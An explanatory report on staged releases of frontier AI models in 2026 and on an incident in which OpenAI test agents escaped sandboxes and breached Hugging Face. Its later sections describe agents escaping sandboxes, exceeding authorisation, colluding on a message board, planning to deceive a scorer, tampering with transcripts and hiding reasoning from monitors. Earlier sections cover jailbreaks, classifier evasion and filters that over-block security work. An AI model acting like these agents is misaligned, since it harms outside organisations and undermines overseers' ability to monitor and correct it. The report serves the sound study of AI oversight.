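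The sources gave two technical reasons. First, reinforcement learning rewards results, so a more capable model also gets better at earning rewards by cheating, including by bypassing safety measures. Second, the most advanced models show less of their reasoning, or write a misleading "cover story" for the people and systems that monitor them. If the second reason is right, it undermines the monitoring OpenAI introduced after July. The long-running model had written that it was evading the scanner, and the same behaviour would be much harder for a monitor to recognise if the model wrote an innocent explanation instead.

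Employees also told Axios they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson denied that the debate is taking place.

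More than two dozen sources make it very likely that some people inside these companies are seriously concerned, but they cannot show how common that concern is. Alarmed people have more reason than others to talk to a reporter, and Axios does not say how many sources came from each company or how many had worked with the models themselves. Several sources may have been passing on the same conversations. Press coverage that repeats the story, such as Daily Sabah's, adds no evidence.

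OpenAI's own reports support some of the technical claims. Its July account confirms that one unreleased model evaded controls, and the company has reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. The claim about cover stories is harder to check without records of what the models wrote and did. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, may be able to examine that claim at OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will assess whether models have attempted subversion during internal use and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

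In *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, published in The New York Times in September, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported on emails the newspaper had seen. Months before the Hugging Face incident, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not adequately monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The emails show that the employees gave the warning, but the claim that OpenAI then added no security measures rests on their word. OpenAI has since acknowledged gaps in its monitoring at the time, which supports the warning.

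Some of Axios's sources favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies and selling access to their abilities through narrower products. That would reduce misuse by customers, but the most capable models would stay in internal use permanently, where the frameworks are least strict and outsiders have the least visibility. The models could also keep helping to build their successors.

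## Releasing a model in stages, or not at all

A developer can give a model to a few organisations first, or sell a version that refuses certain work, and widen access later. The practice goes back to 2019, with OpenAI's language model GPT-2. According to Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?*, OpenAI initially declared the model too dangerous to release, and Dario Amodei, then its research director, argued that the world needed time to prepare. OpenAI released GPT-2 later that year.

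### Four controls

The most obvious control is to limit who can use a model. In a trusted-access programme, the developer checks applicants and gives approved users abilities that other customers do not have. According to Arametis' blog post *OpenAI Ships GPT-5.4-Cyber* (2026), OpenAI's cybersecurity programme has several tiers. Individual researchers prove their identity online, while security companies and operators of critical infrastructure apply through an OpenAI representative. Organisations that want the more capable tiers go through further checks.

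A developer can also block particular abilities by training the model to refuse some requests and running classifiers to catch others. It may pass a blocked request to a weaker model so that the user still gets an answer. In cybersecurity, blocking always hinders some defensive work, because attack and defence overlap. A security team tests its own network by attacking it, and often writes an exploit to prove that a flaw matters. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* states that no system can completely prevent misuse without severely affecting defensive work.

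Monitoring catches some of what blocking misses. A developer can track an account over many conversations and restrict it if the pattern looks like an attack. It can also monitor the model for actions its user never asked for.

These controls work only while the model runs on computers the developer controls. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model unobserved and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Google DeepMind published the weights of Gemma 4, as Tech Jacks Solutions notes, but the three companies did not publish the weights of any model discussed below.

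### Claude Mythos Preview, Fable and Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on sale. It gave the model to a group of partners through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic thought the software industry needed time to prepare. The programmer Simon Willison agreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), and expected other models to have similar abilities before long.

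Anthropic's evidence was the thousands of serious vulnerabilities the model had found, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Mint would normally have discounted such claims, because Anthropic built the model, ran the tests and stood to gain from a reputation for brilliance. It took these seriously partly because the participants in Glasswing included Apple, the Linux Foundation and Google, which competes with Anthropic. The personal website mythos.one lists eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 further organisations.

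No published rule required Anthropic to do this, since its framework has no threshold for hacking skill. Outsiders also did not know what would end the restriction. The 244-page model card was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, and the company announced no plans for a commercial release.

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, with classifiers that passed high-risk requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, for trusted partners, had some of those safeguards lifted. The safeguards made the general release possible. Anthropic still considered the unprotected version too great a cyber risk for the public, as the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* explains.

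If a customer can trick the classifiers, Fable becomes something close to Mythos. The newsletter argued that this could create national security risks serious enough to prompt government intervention. That month, the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to both models, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. The government later set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models before release.

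A week into the suspension, Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that offensive and defensive abilities are too closely related for classifiers to separate cleanly, and that users would find ways around the filters as long as Fable could code well. In his view, Anthropic could prevent this only by giving up on blocking similar requests or by removing much of the model's ability to code.

Anthropic has since made the filters less intrusive. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55 percent fewer requests in early testing than version 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 percent and biology blocks by about 40 percent. If these two categories accounted for all the blocks, roughly three quarters of version 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity (0.75 × 60 + 0.25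 × 40 = 55), so the filters mostly inconvenienced people doing security work. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean the requests it stopped blocking were mainly harmless.

Anthropic had more evidence about how the model behaves for this release. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, METR, and a group called Frontier Design all tested the underlying model beforehand. Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of these scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore be a response to the test, and Anthropic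 acknowledges that this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### How many defenders to let in

OpenAI, by contrast, was expanding its trusted-access programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams when it launched GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026. The company argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide" who gets to defend. By the end of the month it was also rolling out GPT-5.5-Cyber to "critical cyber defenders" (Çelebi, 2026, *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber*). Tech Jacks Solutions, which counted about forty organisations in Glasswing, pointed out that the project left out the vast majority of potential defenders.

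A simple model shows why the size of the group matters. Suppose that defenders repair half of the remaining flaws in the software they cover every two months, and that attackers get an equally strong model after T months. The share of all flaws still open at that point is

1 − s × (1 − 2^(−T/2))

where s is the share of flaws that lie in software the defenders cover. If s is 60 percent and the head start lasts six months, 47.5 percent of the flaws remain. Another six months reduces this only to about 41 percent, because nobody is working on the other software. Raising the coverage to 90 percent instead reduces it to about 21 percent.

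However, a larger group is more likely to leak access to the model. If each participant independently has a one in a thousand chance of letting an attacker use it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 percent with 50 participants and over 99 percent with 5,000. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the advantage of tiers, in which many people get moderate abilities and only a few get the strongest. Glasswing may also protect organizations outside the scheme, because its partners write much of the software that everyone else runs. A hospital that isn't a member, for example, benefits when it installs their fixes.

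### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, then spent three and a half weeks gathering stronger evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Since those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a newer test from 20 serious vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and during it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

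Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, which the company had defined publicly more than 16 months earlier.

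The standard for releasing such a model was much newer. OpenAI described the necessary safeguards and judged Astra's to be sufficient in the same announcement. These safeguards had to stop malicious users from getting help with serious attacks, and to contain the model if it took harmful, unauthorised actions. Outsiders had no chance to comment on the standard before OpenAI applied it.

For malicious users, OpenAI relied partly on jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Astra refused 91.5 percent of these requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can keep trying, though. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

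1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

For Sol it would be over 99 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI backs up the model's refusals with classifiers and closer monitoring of risky accounts. But the refusals alone would probably not stop a patient attacker.

OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions with "honeypots", tempting targets that the model is not supposed to access. It based them on the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the targets in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get round an automated reviewer that had refused it permission.

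These results come from OpenAI's own tests, and a model that recognised the trap would do just as well. Monitoring Astra's written reasoning has a similar weakness, because Astra can hide that reasoning, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) called the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. Organisations in its Daybreak programme got access first. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow "in the coming days". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the early access was meant to let businesses address vulnerabilities. A few days is too little time for businesses to repair much software, or for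 OpenAI to learn much from how people use the model.

The restrictions on Astra's abilities mattered more. Ordinary users could ask it to review code for security flaws, but not to create exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber abilities first, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long agent runs with no obvious connection to security. Users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through the API, the interface for other companies' software, stops. Customers were also unhappy about waiting. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the staggered rollout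 and promised wider access soon. If customers object to a wait of days, a developer will find it hard to keep a stage going long enough to be useful.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but gave it only to vetted cybersecurity experts. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". Google also volunteered to give the US government early access.

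Google first offered Argon through a programme for what Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* calls "high-priority defenders", such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that these users may not resell or share their access. Google planned to extend access next to paying API customers and AI Ultra subscribers, but gave no date for a public release.

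Early testers used Argon to find a flaw in software used by hospitals around the world. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and Google said other advanced models had missed it. The discovery supports giving defenders early access, but it also suggests what an attacker could do with the model. Google trained Argon to refuse help with cyberattacks and monitors its reasoning for signs that it is going beyond what the user intended.

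Google published its fuller account of the risks later. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach on 13 October, and the safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), is dated the same month. The first partners therefore probably had the model before outsiders could read the case for releasing it. The report covers independent testing and the possibility that the model deliberately underperforms. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although some parts are becoming automated.

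Google said it would use testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards before widening access, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. That plan does not specify what result would justify wider access. Google DeepMind's framework, published in April, also left the company to judge when its safeguards against misuse were good enough for release.

### Models held back

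OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's researchers had raised the safety concerns.

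Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. Good results for one version evidently do not guarantee that the next will be good enough. The Preparedness Framework sets no pass mark for staying within scope or reporting honestly, so outsiders cannot tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. The lack of a pass mark also means that OpenAI stopped a release that its published thresholds did not clearly forbid.

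OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it halted GPT-6.1 Astra. This time, paying ChatGPT subscribers and API customers had access at launch, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The model is rated Critical in cybersecurity. It is also the first public OpenAI model rated High in AI self-improvement, but that rating does not restrict release.

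OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. These measures address the ratings, but OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. Outsiders would need both versions' results on the same tests of scope and honest reporting to judge whether seven weeks of work had fixed the problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the new model mainly as better and cheaper for professional work.

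Anthropic's hold is wider but less clearly defined. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had voluntarily taken several steps towards rules he would like to see in law. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that one of these steps is a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Two other reports of the essay describe a narrower pause. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* says Anthropic has postponed "some" launches because its safeguards against misuse are not strong enough. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* also refers to some frontier models.

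A hold on some models leaves Anthropic free to release others, and it had released Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier. Part of the hold may also be older than the essay, since Anthropic had said in August that it had no plan to release Model 2.

According to Business Today, the hold will last until Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. That ties the next stage to a particular weakness, but the condition as reported includes no measure that an outsider could check. Only Anthropic knows which models it would otherwise have released, and when, so outsiders can't easily judge how much it has given up.

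### What early users can teach, and who profits

The main argument for gradual release is that no developer can foresee everything people will do with a model. If only a few people have access, a mistake does less damage and the developer can correct it before expanding access. Gradual release also gives defenders time to find and fix flaws. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, says that successive Claude models have left fewer and subtler bugs to find in the Firefox browser. Yet Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many bugs as Mythos 5.1 in comparable scans. A head start with one model is therefore not enough, because the next model may find flaws that its predecessor missed.

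The choice of early users also affects what a developer learns. Vetted defenders can show where a filter blocks legitimate work, but they have little reason to try to get around the safeguards as a criminal would. A month without misuse by trusted partners is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards will hold once anyone can pay for access. Developers have to get better evidence from people they ask to play the attacker, or from a wider release.

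A restricted release may still be good business. Anthropic covers the first $100 million of Glasswing's usage costs, but Mint reports that participants will eventually pay five times as much for Mythos as for its predecessor, Opus. A reputation for being too dangerous to sell also advertises a model. These commercial benefits don't make the danger less real, and a scheme that pays for itself is easier to keep going. But they make a restricted release poor evidence that a developer is making a sacrifice. Withholding a finished model altogether, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, is better evidence.

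Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to serve its mission. Mowshowitz partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes makes a sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no choice.

The objection that stages favour chosen customers has more support. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* announced that the company had opened its programme to government agencies, security partners and "a trusted group of Google Cloud customers". Anthropic lets enterprise customers use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security even if they are outside its verification programme for cyber defenders. That exception has a safety reason, because scanning code for flaws and tracking repairs is a narrower use than open access to the model. But a small charity that runs important software may need protection just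 as much as a large customer does. Open admission rules, such as OpenAI's identity check for individuals, address some of this unfairness, although OpenAI still decides who reaches the higher tiers.

Restraint may also last only until a rival releases a model. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished its first Claude model and held it back for more safety testing, partly to avoid starting a race. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and the race began anyway. Amodei suspected he had made the right decision but called it "not totally clear-cut".

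The dates in 2026 are consistent with this objection but don't prove it. OpenAI was rolling out GPT-5.5-Cyber 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and less than six weeks after that, Anthropic put Fable on general sale. By then Anthropic also had new classifiers, which could explain the timing equally well. The November hold is evidence against the objection, because Anthropic announced that it was holding models back even though OpenAI had started selling GPT-6.2 Astra 13 days earlier, claiming that it beat Fable 5.2 on professional work at a twentieth of the cost.

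Such cases would be easier to judge if developers published their conditions for release. If Anthropic had stated in April how well its classifiers had to perform before a general release, outsiders could have compared Fable's results with that figure in June. A launch that missed the target would have pointed to commercial pressure. Mowshowitz accepts that the major developers already test models before release and should use third-party testers too, but he doubts that the tests have any "teeth". The tests would constrain a developer more if it announced in advance which result would stop a release.

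## Agents that left their test environments, and the pauses that followed

Withholding a finished model does not prevent harm it causes during training and testing. In 2026, agents in training runs and safety tests got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI twice stopped training its strongest models while it repaired the environments they had got out of.

### A hacking test with impossible tasks

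The most serious case began in a routine test. OpenAI uses a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models can hack, so that it knows which safeguards they need. Each agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to break in and retrieve a piece of data called the flag. The agent works in its own sandbox without direct internet access, but it can install software from a package service inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company switched off the filters that block customers' cyberattacks because they would have hidden what the models can do.

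Some of the tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the benchmark's designers think 30 to 40 percent of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. If the designers are right, models have produced correct answers to some tasks that cannot be solved as intended.

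OpenAI invited Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research to investigate. They spent six days on its premises with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents from 7 July, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95 percent of the agents that took part in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative and had never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

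Persistence becomes a risk when agents face tasks they cannot solve. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that the longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox. The 22 percent of tasks that no model had solved made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. On average, an unsolved task therefore came up about 47 times as often as one that had been solved.

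### Two months of warnings

OpenAI had seen parts of this behaviour before. On 8 May, an agent in a training run got a spreadsheet task that needed files it could not open without internet access. It tried to break into the package service to get online. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file behind. Four days later, another agent with a missing file worked out that other agents used the same service, and left a note there asking for the file. More agents found notes like this and added their own.

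By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the package service. An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access around then. A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to the test and to the improvised message board. On-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

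The agents kept their control for another week, until their traffic crashed the service on 4 July. This time responders found the break-in, took the service offline, rebuilt it and removed the login all the agents had shared. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The 27 June alert is the hardest to excuse, because responders had correctly identified what was happening. OpenAI adds that its incident response leaders did not understand the message board's significance when they approved the repairs in early July. The repairs fixed the flaw the agents had used, but agents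 that had learned to look for such flaws soon found another.

### 1,200 agents on a message board

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed traces of other agents in the rebuilt package service and posted a message asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

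The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, then handed out hundreds of assignments. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others that were nearly out of budget and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but teach the rest something. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have, though they cannot tell how much of the coordination was useful and how much was a distraction.

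Large numbers make a sandbox much harder to secure. Suppose that each agent, working alone, has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. With 10,000 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

If agents share a message board, every agent that reads it can repeat an escape that would otherwise have given only one agent access to the internet. A sandbox test with a few hundred agents could easily miss a weakness that the agents in a full-sized run would find and share.

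### Deceiving a scorer that did not exist

Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the models in the attack were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, also describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

On the same day, Wijk and colleagues published a different explanation. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they already had the answers. But they had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. They hoped records of other test runs on Hugging Face would help them learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

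The agents broke into another company to get around such a check, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include one. They could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had worked out.

Wijk and colleagues' account of the motive is more convincing than OpenAI's, because it explains why the agents kept searching after they had the answers. OpenAI's explanation better fits the first days, when agents asked one another for public material about their tasks. The investigators' evidence is weakened by their heavy reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse far more text than people could read. Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

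Hiding the answers better can stop an agent that only seeks them, but an agent that tries to mislead its grader threatens the evidence that safety decisions depend on. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' data showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. In 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, they succeeded in making the record differ from what had happened, though only in small and obvious trials. OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. That is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless OpenAI meant different logs or different attempts.

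The agents directed all this at the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that reasoned about tampering to fool a person. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but they joined in because they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon took part.

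### What the agents reached

The agents found working Hugging Face logins that users had accidentally exposed online, and used them along with flaws in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of its production servers and took full control of at least one machine. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and read private data, some of which they copied to public pages on the site. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached a product.

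The agents also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal and used it as a base. They stored files in somebody's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or its products.

Its internal systems fared worse. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model, from the same family as Astra, found material that the earlier agents had left in the package service. They used it to regain administrator access, took control of the surrounding group of machines, and opened connections that might have exposed part of OpenAI's research infrastructure to the internet. Stopping a run is therefore not enough to contain it, because a later model can use tools that the run's agents left behind without having to discover anything itself.

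### The victim noticed first

OpenAI did not stop the attack. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators do not know why, but they think an outside process probably ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Its staff later reconstructed more than 17,000 events, Axios reported.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and said it had reported it to law enforcement. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI did not find its agents' activity until 19 July, when a security tool alerted it to their attack on its own systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the logins. OpenAI made its findings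 public on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had acted without malice, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But a page helps only if someone has the authority to stop the work and is willing to use it. When a tool raised an alert on 27 June, people investigated it and the run continued.

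The company also points out that its production safeguards would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, and that its models are far less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with the instructions used in customers' versions. Both points are relevant to the risk from its products, but they are of little use in judging the next test of this kind, in which OpenAI will again need to switch off some of those safeguards.

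Outsiders have confirmed only part of this history. OpenAI set the dates for the independent investigation, which Fortune (2026) noted were narrow. Nearly all the transcripts came from the week of 7 to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the warnings in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI, or the company's response and planned repairs, so what is known about them comes from OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say the text discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions.

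### What training had rewarded

After the incident, OpenAI searched millions of old training and test runs for similar behaviour and found that it had been rewarding models for this behaviour.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page offered no way to set one. The agent explored its surroundings, gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time directly and was also rewarded. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common, and OpenAI found that cheating and the probing of infrastructure both increased during training runs that led to the model behind the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious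 ones, such as those sharing data the agents were not supposed to share, became much more common.

In response, OpenAI has added reward models (systems that score behaviour during training) that penalise unsafe actions, and has set levels of misbehaviour at which staff must step in during a run. It also now tests the alignment of models it uses only internally. Messages from other agents drew most of the 700 into the attack, and OpenAI is trying to make its agents harder to mislead in this way.

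Broken tasks are harder to get rid of. OpenAI tries to fix them but admits that it trains at too large a scale to ensure that every task can be solved in the intended way. Some agents will always be given impossible tasks, so the safer remedy is to reward them for reporting that they are stuck. This conflicts with another of OpenAI's aims, because it also wants models to keep working on hard problems, and a model cannot always tell a hard problem from an impossible one.

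### Other organisations, other causes

Some agents reached real systems without breaking out of their test environments. On 29 July, the testing company Irregular told OpenAI about an exercise in which models had to find hidden information on a simulated network. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but they did, because Irregular had set up the environment wrongly. The target's invented name happened to match that of a real website, and OpenAI says a model attacked the real site, believing it was part of the exercise. Checking the network settings would have prevented this, but making the models more obedient would not have, because the model was doing what the testers had asked.

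Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and found that its models had breached three real organisations, or one for every 47,000 runs. Even a rate this low matters when a developer launches tens of thousands of agents in a few days, as OpenAI did. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents also improvised message boards during incidents, as OpenAI's models had, and link to an incident report by UK AISI on its own cyber testing.

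In September it emerged that OpenAI agents collecting data from US federal government websites had gone beyond their tasks. The Russian news site The Insider reported that they found developers' API keys, which give software access to a service, on the Department of Education's site. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. That count may combine serious intrusions with minor ones, so it indicates how often agents strayed but not how much damage they did.

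### What the developers stopped

OpenAI first responded on 20 July with an emergency shutdown of the service that provided sandboxes for training, as Help Net Security reported, and it blocked ExploitGym altogether. Five days later it ended all training and use of the model behind the attack. Longer pauses followed in August and September.

| | What prompted it | What stopped | What continued | Length | Condition or grounds for restarting |
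|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, emergency stop from 20 July | Evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face | ExploitGym; frontier-model runs in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Code execution soon returned in a more limited, secure form | Varied from one workload to another | A separate review of each workload |
| OpenAI, pause announced on 18 August | The Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might be Critical in hacking | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations; some other work under stricter controls | Two weeks | Stronger and better-tested research environments; wider monitoring |
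| OpenAI, hold on its largest planned RL run | The same | That run | The same | Open-ended; still on hold on 18 August | Tests of the safeguards and more evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
| OpenAI, pause from 20 September | A research model's use of a configuration error to get online | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Agents' attempts to break out of OpenAI's environments, as a test | 11 days | Repairs to the weaknesses found; better monitoring and shutdown systems; no live internet access in frontier training |

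Anthropic also halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Other training could continue during the pause.

Only RL training of the latest models intended for release stopped for the full two weeks of the August pause. Even so, OpenAI reports great cost and delay to its research, and many Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure environments as of 18 August. OpenAI had earlier suspended staff access to a model that kept getting round barriers. Fortune (2026) called the August pause the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety, which is true only if that suspension is excluded.

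On 23 October, OpenAI announced that its September pause had ended about three weeks earlier. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that RL training and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause must have started on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, probably a mistake for 20 September, since the earlier date would mean that OpenAI waited 18 days before pausing. During the pause, the company also withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra and published its guidelines on safety cases for training.

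### Rules or improvisation

OpenAI's framework requires a halt on developing a Critical model, but that rule doesn't explain the pause very well, even though concern about the Critical level was one of the two reasons OpenAI gave for slowing down in August. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense on 18 August, so it had probably begun by 4 August. The company didn't determine that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities until 7 August. The pause also applied to one stage of training across several models, while the framework's halt would have applied to all further development of a particular model.

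Elsewhere, OpenAI presents the August pause as fulfilling a broader promise to slow or stop work whenever continuing would pose an "unacceptable safety risk". That wording leaves managers to decide when the risk is unacceptable, what to stop and for how long. The September pause had even less to do with capability thresholds. A configuration error does not change what a model can do, and OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient.

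So managers largely improvised the pauses. OpenAI's repair plan supports this reading. At the end of August, the company was still working out which kinds of misbehaviour should automatically be reported to senior staff, which teams must be involved, and who may pause work or approve restarting it. It probably wouldn't have needed to do this if adequate rules had existed in July.

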